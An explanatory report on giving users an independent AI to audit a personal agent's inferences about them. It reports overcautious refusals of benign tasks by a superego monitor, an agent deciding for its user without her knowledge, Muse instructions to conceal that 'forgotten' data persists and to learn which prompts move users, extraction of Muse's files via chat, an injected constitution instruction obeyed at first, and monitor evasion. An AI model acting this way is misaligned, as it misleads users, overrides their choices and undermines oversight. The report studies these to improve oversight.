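# Using a separate AI, controlled by the user, to check a personal AI agent's model of that user

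## What a personal AI agent believes about the person it serves

A personal AI agent is software, usually running on a large language model, that acts for one person. It reads their mail, books their travel, fills in forms and negotiates their phone bill. To do this well, it needs beliefs about the person, only some of which come from what the person has told it. It infers the rest, including what they would want if they stopped to think. One proposal for catching mistakes is for the person to run a second AI, outside the control of the company that supplies the agent, to inspect and challenge these beliefs.

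The person is the agent's *principal*, the word lawyers and economists use for someone on whose behalf another party acts. The agent that acts for them is the *main agent*, and the company that supplies and runs it is the *vendor*. Everything the main agent stores, infers or implicitly assumes about its principal makes up the *principal model*. An *inference* is a claim about the principal that the main agent derived and the principal never stated. (To say that an agent "believes" something is shorthand. Nothing here depends on whether software has beliefs, only on its acting as if certain things about a person were true.)

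Personal AI agents reached the general public around September 2026. El Español's *Nacen los agentes de IA personales y muere la privacidad* (2026) lists OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse, and Instinct, a WhatsApp-based agent from a 14-person startup. Muse had 4 million users by early October, according to Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026).

### Mara's interview

In an invented case, Mara is looking for work, and her agent manages her inbox and calendar. During one bad month, she talks to it three times about her father, who needs care. When she is later invited to a job interview in another city, the agent declines in her name because it predicts that, on reflection, she would put her father's care first. She never told it so; it inferred this from those three conversations.

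The agent may well be right, since plenty of people in Mara's position would turn the interview down and be glad they did. But Mara didn't make the decision, and she may not find out that there was one.

A real product might do this. Meta (2026) says that Muse checks with the user before it sends an email. But Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives worry about people approving requests by reflex when they face too many, so Muse lets lower-risk tasks go ahead once the user has authorised them. A scheduling reply sent under a standing permission could fall under either rule. Muse also shows its user an audit trail of what it has done and plans to do, but Mara might find "declined interview" there and still not learn what the agent had assumed about her.

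Under the proposal, Mara would run an *auditing AI*, or *auditor*, a separate system that she chooses and controls and that is independent of the vendor. The auditor reads as much of the principal model as it can access, looks for weakly supported inferences, and issues challenges. A *challenge* is an objection to one inference, put to the principal or the main agent along with its evidence. For example, the auditor might tell Mara that the agent ranks her father's care above any job, based only on three conversations from a single month, and ask whether that is how she sees it. Nobody appears to have deployed a complete system like this, so most of the evidence about it comes from related settings. Muse does have a companion agent called Sentinel, which must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. But Meta supplies both, and Sentinel vets Muse's actions rather than the model of the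 user that led to them.

### Four layers, and four ways to be wrong

The principal model has four layers. In Mara's case they might look like this.

| Layer | What it might hold about Mara | Where it sits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated facts in memory | Her father needs care | Text in a memory file |
| Inferred traits | She puts family before career | Text in a memory file or profile page |
| Latent user representation | Whatever makes the model write to her as to someone worn out | The model's internal activations while it runs |
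| Predicted reflective wish | If she thought it over, she would turn the interview down | Sometimes a note or plan, sometimes only the agent's choice |

The agent may have a stated fact wrong because it recorded something Mara never said, applied to her something she said about a friend, or kept a fact that is no longer true. It may also have recorded her words accurately when they were untrue, since people joke, exaggerate, and draft letters for other people. Checking the transcript catches errors in the record, but only Mara can catch an untrue statement that was recorded accurately.

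An inferred trait is a claim about what a person is generally like, based on a sample of what they said or did. The claim can be false, but more often it is probably true of some period or part of the person's life, and the agent has applied it too broadly. For example, "puts family before career" might describe Mara exactly during the month in question but poorly over the year around it. The transcript alone can't show whether the trait holds more generally, because the agent inferred the trait from that transcript. More evidence about Mara would help, and so would asking her, although people don't always judge their own character well.

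The *latent user representation* is the part of the principal model held in a language model's internal activations and not written in any file. A language model turns the text it reads into large arrays of numbers, and those numbers can carry information about the writer that isn't put into words anywhere. The representation contains no sentences that could be true or false, so it counts as wrong when the model responds as though Mara were someone she isn't, for instance by leaving options that involve travel off every list it gives her. Correcting the memory file may not fix this, because the model forms the representation again from whatever text it reads. Inspecting the representation directly requires access to the model's internals.

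A *reflective wish* is what the principal would want after fuller information and careful thought, as opposed to what they say or choose now. Some designers want agents to aim at something close to this. *Guardian Angels*, an essay, proposes highly personalised language models that emulate their user's values and preferences in order to amplify the principal rather than replace them. But a model can closely match a person's current preferences and still get their reflective wish wrong. If it copied Mara's preferences as they stood in her bad month, it would copy the hasty ones too.

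It is hard to say what would count as a mistake about a reflective wish, because the prediction concerns a Mara who has had information and time that the actual Mara hasn't had. If she says today "I wanted that interview", that is strong evidence against the agent, but not quite a refutation. Nor would "good, I couldn't have faced it" quite confirm the prediction. The agent might be wrong about her values, or right about her values but wrong about the circumstances (perhaps a relative could step in for a while). There may also be no single answer, because Mara's decision would depend on which consideration she happened to dwell on first, in which case the agent's error is being confident in one answer.

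The layers also depend on one another. The agent based its refusal on a prediction of what the user would want, based that prediction on a trait it had inferred, and inferred the trait from three conversations. The refusal could be a mistake even if every line in the memory file is accurate.

### What ChatGPT wrote down about its users

The most careful measurements of a written principal model are of ChatGPT's saved memories. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) studied data donated by 80 regular users, nearly all from Europe and the United States, who had requested it under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. ChatGPT saves a memory by calling an internal tool named "bio", so the researchers could find each entry in the logs, along with the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 entries in the accounts of 65 of the 80 users.

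Users explicitly asked for only about 4% of the memory entries ChatGPT created. Dash and colleagues searched the messages that triggered the entries for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found an explicit request behind 84 entries. This method will miss some unusually phrased requests and count some uses of "remember" that weren't commands, but correcting for these errors wouldn't plausibly make requests more than a small minority. OpenAI's policy lets ChatGPT save details that might be useful later without waiting for the user to ask.

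The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label the entries by the mental states they describe, and 52% contained some psychological information. A few of these read like amateur diagnosis, such as one that records a fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions. But desires were by far the largest category, present in 73% of the psychological entries, and they include ordinary preferences and goals. If someone types that they want to learn Spanish, the system can record that desire without inferring anything. The share of entries that consists of inferred traits must therefore be smaller than 52%.

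Some of the material was sensitive. By GPT-4o's labels, 28% of entries held personal data as the GDPR defines it and 7% fell into its specially protected categories, most often health. OpenAI's stated policy is that ChatGPT should not save such sensitive details unless the user asks. (The labels are shakier here than for the psychological categories: on a sample of 100 entries the model agreed with human annotators 74% of the time.)

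Dash and colleagues report that 84% of ChatGPT's memories were directly grounded in what the user had said. They measured the fraction of an entry's tokens (roughly, words) that also occur in the user's history, so the 84% is better read as an average overlap than as a count of entries that passed a test. The history also includes ChatGPT's own earlier memories. Without them, the overlap was 63% with everything the user had typed in that conversation and 47% with the triggering message alone.

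This isn't necessarily a problem, since an earlier entry may record something the user said. Part of the increase also probably comes from the wording of the entries, because many begin with the word "User", which is common in earlier entries but which people seldom type about themselves. But Dash and colleagues suggest that old memories may influence new ones. This matters for anyone checking an agent, because a mistaken entry from January can make a mistaken entry in June look well supported.

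A second test used GPT-4o to judge whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported, and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. Two researchers rated 50 entries by hand and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time.

"Not directly grounded" means that the transcript doesn't contain the claim, which may still be true, so the bottom 9% is not ChatGPT's error rate. One of the unsupported entries gives a user's name. The user had uploaded a file with a request for a cover letter, and the name was very likely correct, but the judge never saw the file. Another user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. The judge called that weakly supported, which is fair, though most people who make that request do like the band.

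A memory can also score perfectly on both tests and still be a poor guide to what the user wants, which is worse for Mara. Suppose she typed late one night that she could never leave her father. A memory that recorded this would pass both tests, even though it might not reflect what she wants. This part of the study compared entries only with transcripts, and finding an error rate would require comparing them with the people who typed them.

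Dash and colleagues also trained open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to imitate the way ChatGPT writes memories. The best model, trained on fewer than a hundred examples from five users, wrote entries that averaged about 0.7 in similarity of meaning to ChatGPT's real ones, on a scale where 1 is identical. An outsider who has a person's transcripts can therefore make a rough guess at what the vendor's system has noted about them.

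These findings carry over to agents only to a limited extent. The participants came from a recruitment site for paid research and had each held at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT. The entries are written text, so they provide evidence about stated facts and inferred traits, but not about latent representations or reflective wishes. The data also come from people talking to ChatGPT, where a wrong memory leads to an ill-fitting answer that the user can see. An agent with the same wrong memory may decline an interview without the user seeing it.

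### What Muse keeps

Muse acts for people, and outsiders have been able to read its files. Each user's Muse runs on a virtual machine, a computer in Meta's cloud reserved for that user. Karan Joshi, an independent security researcher, asked Muse through the ordinary chat window to copy and share its software files, and it did. WIRED published his findings on 3 October 2026, according to Thomas's *Muse : l’IA de Meta prépare des fiches sur vos proches*. Time published its own analysis of Muse's instructions three days later.

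Joshi found instructions for an hourly process that creates "a page for every person in the user's life". These people include family, partners, friends, colleagues and even people the user merely follows, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it*, which relays the WIRED report. The pages have headings for facts, history, the relationship, things in common, open threads and ways to strengthen the bond. Infobae's *Muse, la IA de Meta, usa los datos de los usuarios* (2026) reports that they can include house moves, shared savings goals, birthdays and past arguments. Time adds that the hourly updates also cover the user, and that the pages track "tensions and alliances" within a social group.

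Muse's instructions openly call for inferences about the user. Muse is to work out the user's goals, including those they "have not said out loud", and to learn which prompts move them. The instructions give the example of a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 PM. A nightly analysis reviews the day's conversations. If Mara used Muse, these instructions would direct it to look for unspoken goals such as "wants to put her father first".

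The same files require Muse to keep to the available evidence in its pages on people, and to treat an invented detail as worse than a gap. Peter James, a developer whose reading of the files Thomas summarises, found background tasks that compare new information with the original messages, and memory files with references to the exchange each item came from. This is good design, and it would make an auditor's work much easier. But it is a little at odds with the search for unspoken goals, since no message states them. The reporting establishes what Muse's designers want it to do, but gives no figure for how often the pages are right.

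Actual pages may also be thinner than the design suggests. Amanda Caswell of Tom's Guide asked her Muse what it knew and got little beyond what she had told it: three children, a household keen on soccer, her job, where they live. It had no names of people outside the household. This is one person's experience, and she had connected few of her accounts. She also relied largely on asking the agent, and an agent's answer about its own files can be unintentionally incomplete.

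Meta did not dispute Time's findings. According to Infobae, its spokesman Daniel Roberts told WIRED that any useful agent needs context about its user and the people around them, which lets Muse recognise the sender of an invoice as the plumber who did the bathroom. He said that the information is either public or something the user chose to share. Carissa Véliz, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, objected that people give these systems far more information than they get back, and that the danger extends to what a system infers, correctly or not. Véliz's objection seems stronger on this point, because Mara chose to talk about her father but did not choose the conclusion the agent drew.

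Muse also passes on some of what it learns. Meta says it keeps Muse's data away from its advertising systems and from other users' agents. But the instructions Time read have agents remove names and other identifying details and pass on general lessons, such as when nudges persuade best. Meta replied that it uses these lessons to improve the product as a whole and does not share them directly between users' machines.

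Meta promises that people can always tell Muse to "forget" specific things it has learned. Time found that such a request does not necessarily erase the message in which the user shared the information, and that the instructions direct Muse not to mention this. The harm may be small for a stated fact, since the user can scroll up and see the message, but it could be larger for an inference. If Mara has Muse forget that she puts her father first, but the three conversations remain, Muse could reread them and reach the same conclusion. The reporting does not establish whether Muse does this.

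The pages on other people complicate the idea of a principal model. Mara's father would have a page in her Muse even if he had never heard of it. TecnoAndroid's *Meta Muse crea schede su amici e colleghi, anche senza consenso* quotes a notice to non-users in which Meta's help centre acknowledges this. Infobae points out that only the person who installed Muse has the controls, which gives the father an obvious reason to complain. The most consequential claim about Mara might be on his page, under a heading about their relationship, and an auditor that read only her own profile would miss it. But an auditor that reads his page is one more system with information about him.

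Muse's users can browse these files and export a copy, though Time doubts that most of them know this. Meta plans an encrypted version for later in 2026, with a key that only the user will hold. An auditor could therefore start with the written layers of Muse's principal model once Mara gave it the export. The export would not include the latent representation, but it might include the prediction that lost her the interview, if the agent wrote it down before sending the refusal.

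## The case for an auditor that the user controls

The idea of using one program to check another is older than personal agents. In 2016, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed it in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* and argued it again for lawyers in *Keeping AI Legal*. They wanted to split AI programs into operational programs, which do work such as driving a car or approving a loan, and oversight programs, which they called "AI Guardians". The oversight programs would watch the operational ones and correct those that strayed from the law or from their programmers' guidelines.

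### AI Guardians

Etzioni and Etzioni argue mainly that people can't check AI systems unaided. The systems go on learning after release, so they may drift from their original guidelines, and nobody can follow the changes as they happen. They are also opaque. Etzioni and Etzioni imagine a bank whose loan software rejects black applicants with good credit scores, even though the bank told it to ignore race. A court would want to know whether somebody secretly told the software to use race or whether it learned to do so from the data. They argue that an expert witness couldn't find out by reading the program, so the court needs another program to examine it.

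The two articles list several types of guardian. An interrogator works out after the event why a system acted as it did, such as why a company's drones keep crashing. An auditor reviews decisions, and might find that financial-planning software steers customers towards products its developers profit from. A monitor in a self-driving car makes sure the car doesn't learn to speed from the human drivers around it. An inspector reviews security programs and follows up on break-ins. An enforcer warns a contractor whose computers keep getting hacked and, if the contractor ignores the warnings, alerts its clients.

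One of the paper's examples is close to Mara's case. Suppose a bank's software calls in the loan of a customer who has cancer. The software may have used hospital records that it had no right to, or it may have inferred the illness from the customer's shopping (a wig, a lot of soap, vitamin supplements). An interrogator would establish which, and so whether the bank obtained its information legally. If the customer was well and had bought the wig for a play, the interrogator could answer that question correctly and still leave the software's mistake about the customer in place.

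The last type, the ethics bot, is the only one meant to follow the user's values rather than the law or the manufacturer's values. It infers a person's moral preferences from their past behavior, partly using files on their own computers, and instructs their other machines accordingly. It might tell a financial program to buy only green investments and to donate every year to the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Like Mara's agent, the ethics bot has a principal model and the power to act on it. The Etzionis' plan includes guardians that check whether machines obey the law, but none that checks the ethics bot's model of its user.

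Etzioni and Etzioni also argue that a guardian needn't be smarter than the system it oversees, as long as that system can't outwit it. They compare it to a circuit breaker, which is much simpler than the wiring it protects. The comparison is less reassuring for a personal agent, because a circuit breaker checks a current against a fixed limit, and an auditor has no such limit for judging whether Mara wanted an interview. They say they have no new answer to the question of who guards the guardians, and they ask for an off-switch.

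### Agents that work for the user

Most of the Etzionis' guardians could belong to anyone, such as a court, a hospital or a manufacturer. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) focuses on ownership. It criticises *platform agents*, which are controlled by, and designed to serve, a company that dominates search, messaging or shopping, or hopes to. Unlike a lawyer, who represents one side, a platform mediates between buyers and sellers, takes a cut, and decides how they may deal with each other. Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to work the same way.

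They think an agent's knowledge of its user makes this worse. Today's advertising systems work from statistical patterns across billions of people, and any one advertisement usually fails. An agent would draw on years of dealings with one person and know them "like a close friend", which would let a self-interested company manipulate them far more precisely. Users would also find it hard to switch agents, since a new one would have to learn everything again. If they're right, the principal model is a commercial asset, and the vendor has a reason to keep it from others, including an auditor.

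Kapoor and colleagues predicted that platform agents would come first because the platforms already had users and data and had invested billions in AI. That prediction has held up fairly well. The first personal agents include one from Meta and one from OpenAI, which they had named as an aspiring platform. Their prediction about manipulation is harder to judge. Muse's instructions to learn which prompts get its user to act are the kind of thing they feared, but a well-timed nudge can benefit both the user and the company.

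Their alternative is the *agent advocate*, which is controlled by the user and acts only for the user. It would run on the user's hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. They make three demands on its behalf.

- **Compute and models.** The public should have access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns. A small firm that builds on a platform's model can lose its access when the platform changes its mind, and Kapoor and colleagues doubt that people will soon be able to run good enough models on their own devices.
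- **Open standards.** Agents from different makers need common protocols, along with credentials that show what an agent is and who answers for it. They also propose clearinghouses, independent servers that would handle transactions between agents and watch for fraud and collusion.
- **Market regulation.** Regulators should stop platforms from shutting out other people's agents, and should make sure that users can take their data with them when they switch.

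An auditor would need much the same things as an agent advocate, but it is a smaller proposal. An agent advocate replaces the platform agent, so it has to be good at tasks like booking flights. An auditor only has to be good at finding mistakes, and Mara could keep the agent she likes, though she would still depend on the vendor to hand over the material the auditor reads. Even with an agent advocate, Mara would still need an auditor, because an advocate that was entirely loyal to her could draw the wrong conclusion from three conversations about her father.

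Kapoor and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, that firms building advocates would face the same temptations as platforms, and that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed. They reply that their three demands would help, and that agents can do things earlier tools couldn't, such as combining feeds from several social networks so that users lose less by leaving one. This seems a better answer to the history of failure than to the problem of loyalty, because making it easier to switch agents only helps people who have noticed that theirs is disloyal.

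### Separating the data from the model

In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, a December 2025 essay, the security researcher Bruce Schneier starts from accuracy. Security engineers traditionally aim for confidentiality (outsiders can't read the data), availability (the owner can read the data) and integrity (the data are correct and nobody has tampered with them). Schneier thinks the field has neglected integrity, and that this has made personal assistants worse. He says they can't tell who we are from who we used to be, which fairly describes what went wrong with Mara, and that they have no mechanism for correcting the sources of their errors.

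One proposal is to keep a person's data in their own store, separate from any AI system that uses it. The store would hold emails, purchases, and conclusions that other systems have drawn about the person. Many different models could read it, including ones the person didn't choose. The store would need a way to prove that its contents are accurate, for example to a bank considering a loan. The user would decide who sees which parts and could check who had seen them. The store would need protection against unauthorized people reading or changing the data, and it would have to be simple enough for people with no security training to use.

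If the agent's inferences about Mara sat in a store that she controlled, she could let a second AI audit them without asking the vendor. She could also mark the bad month as out of date, and every model that used the store would get the correction.

But Schneier mostly uses "audit" to mean a record of access. It would show Mara that her agent read her messages about her father on Tuesday, but not whether the agent drew a sensible conclusion from them. The store would also contain only what vendors put into it, so it would omit anything the agent never wrote down. Schneier discloses that he works on a system of this kind at a company called Inrupt. That is a reason to want other people's estimates of how readily vendors would cooperate, though it doesn't make the design worse.

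### The argument in four premises

Put together, these proposals support an argument that none of them makes in full.

1. The vendor has interests of its own, which sometimes differ from the principal's.
2. The main agent cannot be the only witness to its own errors.
3. The principal lacks the time and skill to check the principal model unaided.
4. A separate AI that is loyal to the principal can check it.

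So the principal should have such an AI.

The first premise is easy to accept even if vendors act in good faith. A vendor wants an agent that people enjoy using, and people don't enjoy constant questions, so the vendor has a reason to let the agent guess. The vendor will lose customers over wrong guesses only if those customers notice them.

The second reason would hold even if the vendor had no interests of its own. If Mara asks her agent to reconsider, it will probably read the same three conversations in the same way. *High-Stakes AI Decisions Need to Be Automatically Audited* recommends questioning a system from outside with hypothetical cases. It argues that a neutral third party is a far better check on bias than explanations controlled by the algorithm's creator. An auditor could show Mara's agent the same invitation without mentioning her father and see whether the agent still declines.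 The agent's own records are still useful evidence, but they shouldn't be the only evidence.

The third premise is weaker than it was in 2016, because much of a modern principal model is in plain language. The ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues found average about 32 per account, and most people could read 32 short notes in one short sitting. Tracing each note to the conversations behind it takes longer, and Muse updates its pages every hour. Still, the work doesn't require especially technical skill. If someone told Mara that "puts family before career" rested on one bad month, she could probably say at once what she thought of it. She mainly needs help finding that line among the others.

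Most of the difficulty lies in the fourth premise, which requires the auditor to be separate, loyal and competent. Separation is a matter of degree. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) argues that professional codes treat independence as a yes-or-no property of people and money, which isn't enough for AI auditors. The person in charge of the auditor may be independent while the auditor runs on the infrastructure of the company it is auditing, uses that company's credentials, or belongs to the same family of models as the agent it audits. Mara could choose her own auditor and unknowingly pick the model that declined her interview.

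*LLM Wardens* (2026) provides some evidence that a second model can help the person it works for. In its experiment, private warnings cut a manipulative model's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%. But even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also requires that no other safeguard would do the job better or more cheaply. The table shows where this report tests each point.

| Section | Premise | What is at issue |
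| --- | --- | --- |
| The objection that a second AI only moves the trust problem | 4 | Whether Mara has more reason to trust the auditor than the agent |
| The case for relying on vendors, the law or professional auditors instead | 1, 3 | Whether others can restrain the vendor or do the checking for her |
| What an outside auditor can see and how it can test the agent | 2, 4 | Whether an outsider can get evidence that the agent doesn't control |
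| Whether the two systems make the same mistakes | 4 | Whether the auditor would notice what the agent missed |
| Whether the two systems could collude | 4 | Whether the auditor would stay separate |
| Who builds the auditor and who pays for it | 1, 4 | Whether the auditor's maker has awkward interests too |
| Who decides when the two systems disagree about the person | 3 | Whether Mara can judge a challenge once she has it |

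### The superego agent

*Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that is the nearest existing design built around a user's own values. It adds a superego agent, named after Freud's term for the conscience, to check the main agent. The user picks from a library of rule sets called "Creed Constitutions", such as a vegan one or one for Jewish dietary law, and sets each on a scale from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute mandate). Before the main agent acts, the superego agent reads its plan and can allow it, block it, suggest a change or ask the user. A set of basic safety rules, the "universal ethical floor", applies whatever the user chooses. Another draft of the paper gives the example of a superego agent placed between an agent that searches for a product and one that buys it.

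The prototype was tested on two standard collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AgentHarm. On HarmBench, which includes prompts written to trick models into harmful answers, it cut the success rate of attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 9.1% to 2.1%. AgentHarm gives agents both harmful tasks they should refuse and benign tasks they should carry out.

| Set-up on AgentHarm | Harmful tasks refused | Benign tasks refused |
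| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 52.6% | about 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with superego | 99.4% | about 75%, then about 50% after tuning |
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 72.0% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with superego, before final tuning | 100% | 52.3% at first |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with superego, after final tuning | 96.6% | 2.27% |

The paper's abstract gives the 100% figure for Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, but the final version, which refused fewer benign tasks than earlier versions, scored 96.6%. That is still a large improvement on 72%, without extra refusals of benign tasks. The team rewrote the superego's instructions twice in plain English, for instance telling it to assume that users are allowed to use their own email accounts. They say they wrote no rules for particular test prompts, but they tuned the instructions in response to the same tasks they used to measure the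 result, so a new set of tasks might give a lower score.

Watson and colleagues reviewed 19 early cases in which the superego refused a benign task, and judged 11 of the refusals appropriate, 3 debatable and 5 plainly mistaken. Still, if an auditor objected to half of an agent's reasonable inferences, Mara would soon learn to dismiss its challenges without reading them.

The bigger problem here is that the benchmark tests used only the ethical floor. The paper describes an experiment in which the superego would stop a shopping agent from buying nuts for someone with an allergy, but reports no results from it. The figures are therefore evidence that a second model can catch requests most people would call harmful, but not that it can apply one person's values.

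Two less formal trials are closer to that question, and neither is entirely encouraging. In one, the team loaded 28 constitutions and had an agent plan a picnic. The agent drew on only a few of them and justified its choices by citing others that didn't exist, including a "Rawlsian" one. An auditor reading a long file about Mara might likewise overlook most of it and invent material that isn't there. In the other trial, the team hid an instruction in a constitution that told the superego to override certain requests and have the agent write a poem about trees. The superego complied at first, then began to refuse after repeated attempts. Watson and colleagues see an almost intuitive suspicion in the later refusals. The initial compliance seems at least as important, because an auditor will mostly read text that the vendor's agent wrote.

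The superego agent also only compares a plan with values the user has declared. It doesn't check whether the personal agent has understood the user, which is the check Mara needs. If she had chosen a "family first" constitution and set it to 4, the superego agent would probably have approved the message declining her interview. A rule such as "ask me before turning down anything to do with work" would have stopped the message, and the superego agent could have enforced it without any information about her father. But Mara would have had to think of that rule before the invitation arrived.

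## The objection that a second AI only moves the trust problem

Mara wants an auditor because she can't tell whether her agent has understood her. But she can't see inside the auditor either. It is probably another language model from another company, and it also reads her private conversations and draws conclusions from them. If she needs an auditor because she can't check the agent, then she also needs a third system to check the auditor, and a fourth to check the third. Either the chain never ends, or it ends in a system that Mara trusts without checking, in which case, the objection goes, she might as well trust the agent.

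Hurwicz (2007), in his economics Nobel lecture *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, takes this puzzle from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to put wives under guard because nobody could trust the guards. Hurwicz argues that enforcement may still be possible, even though each guardian seems to need another and an infinity of guardians "is not usually available".

### Three different complaints

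People who say that an auditor "only moves the trust problem" may mean that Mara still has to trust something, that she is no safer, or that she has let in a new party who could hurt her. Only some of these claims are true.

Mara still has to trust something, as she would with any safeguard. The objection only counts against the auditor if she has to trust it as much as she had to trust the agent, and she may not have to. The agent can write to employers in her name, while an auditor that only reads and reports can't. The auditor also has to show its evidence. If it objects to the agent's claim that she "puts family before career", she can check the objection without knowing how the auditor works, by opening the three conversations it cites and looking at the dates.

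An auditor can make Mara safer even though it needs checking too. A mistake gets past both systems only if the agent makes it and the auditor misses it, so even a mediocre auditor helps, as long as it doesn't miss the same cases the agent gets wrong. However, Mara can check only what the auditor tells her. If it reports nothing, the agent may have understood her perfectly, or the auditor may be useless.

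The complaint that the auditor adds a new party is correct. The auditor holds a second copy of Mara's secrets, which someone could steal, and it might persuade her to reject a correct inference. Making the auditor better at catching mistakes doesn't remove the risk of theft. Limiting what it can store, send and do would help more.

### Ending the chain with a person

In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, the Etzionis ask for an off-switch that puts a person at the end of the chain. They give the final say to the people who build and employ the technology, because those people are responsible for it. That works reasonably well for a company with a fleet of drones. In Mara's case, the vendor builds the agent and Mara employs it, and she wants an auditor because she and the vendor may want different things.

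An off-switch also helps only if someone knows when to press it. The Etzionis argued that people need guardians because they can't monitor AI systems unaided, so putting a person in charge of the guardians is a little awkward. The Etzionis could reply that this person has an easier job, since she only has to judge a few reports from a guardian rather than everything the agent does.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gives some evidence on how well people do the harder job. Its 36 participants oversaw AI agents whose work could contain a silent defect. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

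This weakens the case for relying on an off-switch alone. But the participants mostly failed to find the right evidence, and an auditor's job is to find it. If the auditor never shows Mara the right line, though, she will probably feel just as confident.

### Ending the chain with open code

Another reply is to end the chain of checkers with one that anyone can inspect. Caleb Watney, a technology policy associate at the R Street Institute think tank, suggested this in the institute's *Experts*, in response to the Etzionis' proposal for guardians to oversee AI systems in medical care. He says that if the guardians' inputs and functions are public, then in some sense "everyone watches the watcher".

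The maker of Mara's auditor could publish the program, its instructions and the model it runs on for outsiders to test. This is an advantage over the principal model, which concerns only Mara and which others have little reason to examine. But the auditor's inputs are her conversations about her father, which she can't publish, so only she could check what it did with them.

Publishing a language model also reveals less than publishing an ordinary program. Anyone can read the instructions that tell the auditor to look for weakly supported inferences. But the model is a huge collection of numbers, and people can't predict by reading them whether it will object to a conclusion drawn from three sad conversations.

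Reading the code isn't enough to verify even an ordinary program. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed this with a compiler, which translates the readable source code that programmers write into an executable, the file that the computer runs and people hardly ever read. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, built an attack on Unix's C compiler in three steps.

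1. He changed the compiler so that it recognised the program that handles logins. Whenever it compiled that program, it added a secret password that would let Thompson into any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have spotted this.
2. He made the compiler recognise its own source code too. Whenever it compiled a new version of itself, it added both tricks to the new version.
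3. He compiled this source code once, installed the result, and deleted both tricks from the source.

After that, the compiler was still corrupt even though its source code was clean. A user could read every line, find nothing wrong, recompile the compiler from the clean source, and get another corrupt compiler. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." In the abstract of *Reflections on trusting trust*, he suggests that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software.

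This is a clear example of the regress. To check the compiler, the user needs other tools, and an attacker could have corrupted those as well. Thompson subverted the disassembler, a tool for examining executables, so that it would hide the attack. He tried this on another group at Bell Labs, who never noticed.

### How a second compiler exposes the first

Programmers nevertheless found a practical way to catch Thompson's attack by adding a second compiler that they also couldn't fully verify. Henry Spencer posted the idea in 1998. David Wheeler named it *diverse double-compiling* and developed it, first in a short paper and then in his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009).

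In the simplest case, the user has a suspect compiler, its published source code, and a second compiler that somebody else made independently.

She first compiles the suspect's source code with the independent compiler. The resulting file will differ from the suspect, since two compilers rarely produce the same machine code. But if the source code accurately describes the suspect, the new file should *behave* like it.

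She then uses the new file to compile the same source code again. If the new file behaves like the suspect, it should turn that source into exactly the file that the suspect's makers released. She compares the result with the released file bit for bit. If they match, the suspect contains nothing that isn't in its source code. If they differ, something is wrong, though the cause may be innocent. The suspect never runs during these two compilations, so it can't interfere.

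In his short 2005 paper, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler tried this on a small compiler called tcc, with the widely used GCC as the independent compiler. The files didn't match at first. After much effort, he traced the difference to two ordinary problems: tcc mishandled certain 8-bit numbers, and it left two unused bytes unset when it stored some constants. He patched both and got an exact match. His dissertation adds a formal proof and more demonstrations, including one on GCC itself and one on a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

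Wheeler calls the independent compiler "trusted" if there is good reason to think that it contains nothing that would affect this particular test. It can have other flaws, even an attack on another program, and still be suitable. An attacker who wants to escape detection must corrupt both compilers in compatible ways, and the user can repeat the test with a third and a fourth compiler.

Wheeler also gives two reasons for not simply switching to the compiler the user trusts. It may be slow or lack features, and relying on it alone would have "merely moved" the attack, because she would then have to protect that compiler perfectly. If she uses it as a separate check, the attacker has to subvert both compilers.

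This is the best answer to the regress that I know of from engineering. It distinguishes replacing an agent from checking it, which are easy to confuse. Mara would only move her trust if she replaced her vendor's agent with one from a company she liked better, but keeping the agent and having another system check it might reduce how much she needs to trust either one.

### Where the comparison with compilers breaks down

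The test works because the source code determines every bit of the correct compiler. There is no comparable standard for a model of Mara. Her transcripts come closest, but two careful readers could finish them with different, defensible views of her. So neither agreement nor disagreement between the auditor and the agent shows whether the agent's view of her is right.

Wheeler thought even small mismatches were a problem. Some compilers write the time into their output, so two files may differ even if nobody has tampered with them. He called it "extremely difficult" to show that such differences are harmless when an adversary might have hidden malicious changes among them.

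*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) shows how difficult it can be to check an answer by comparing it with another. It studies monitors for a service that holds many customers' data. When a customer asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, the monitor has to judge whether the answer contains data from another customer's record. One method is to run the request again with the other customers' data changed and compare the two answers. When the monitor compared only the requested detail, it caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. When it counted any difference, it caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean answers, because the wording varies from run to run. Descriptions of a person vary far more than these answers do.

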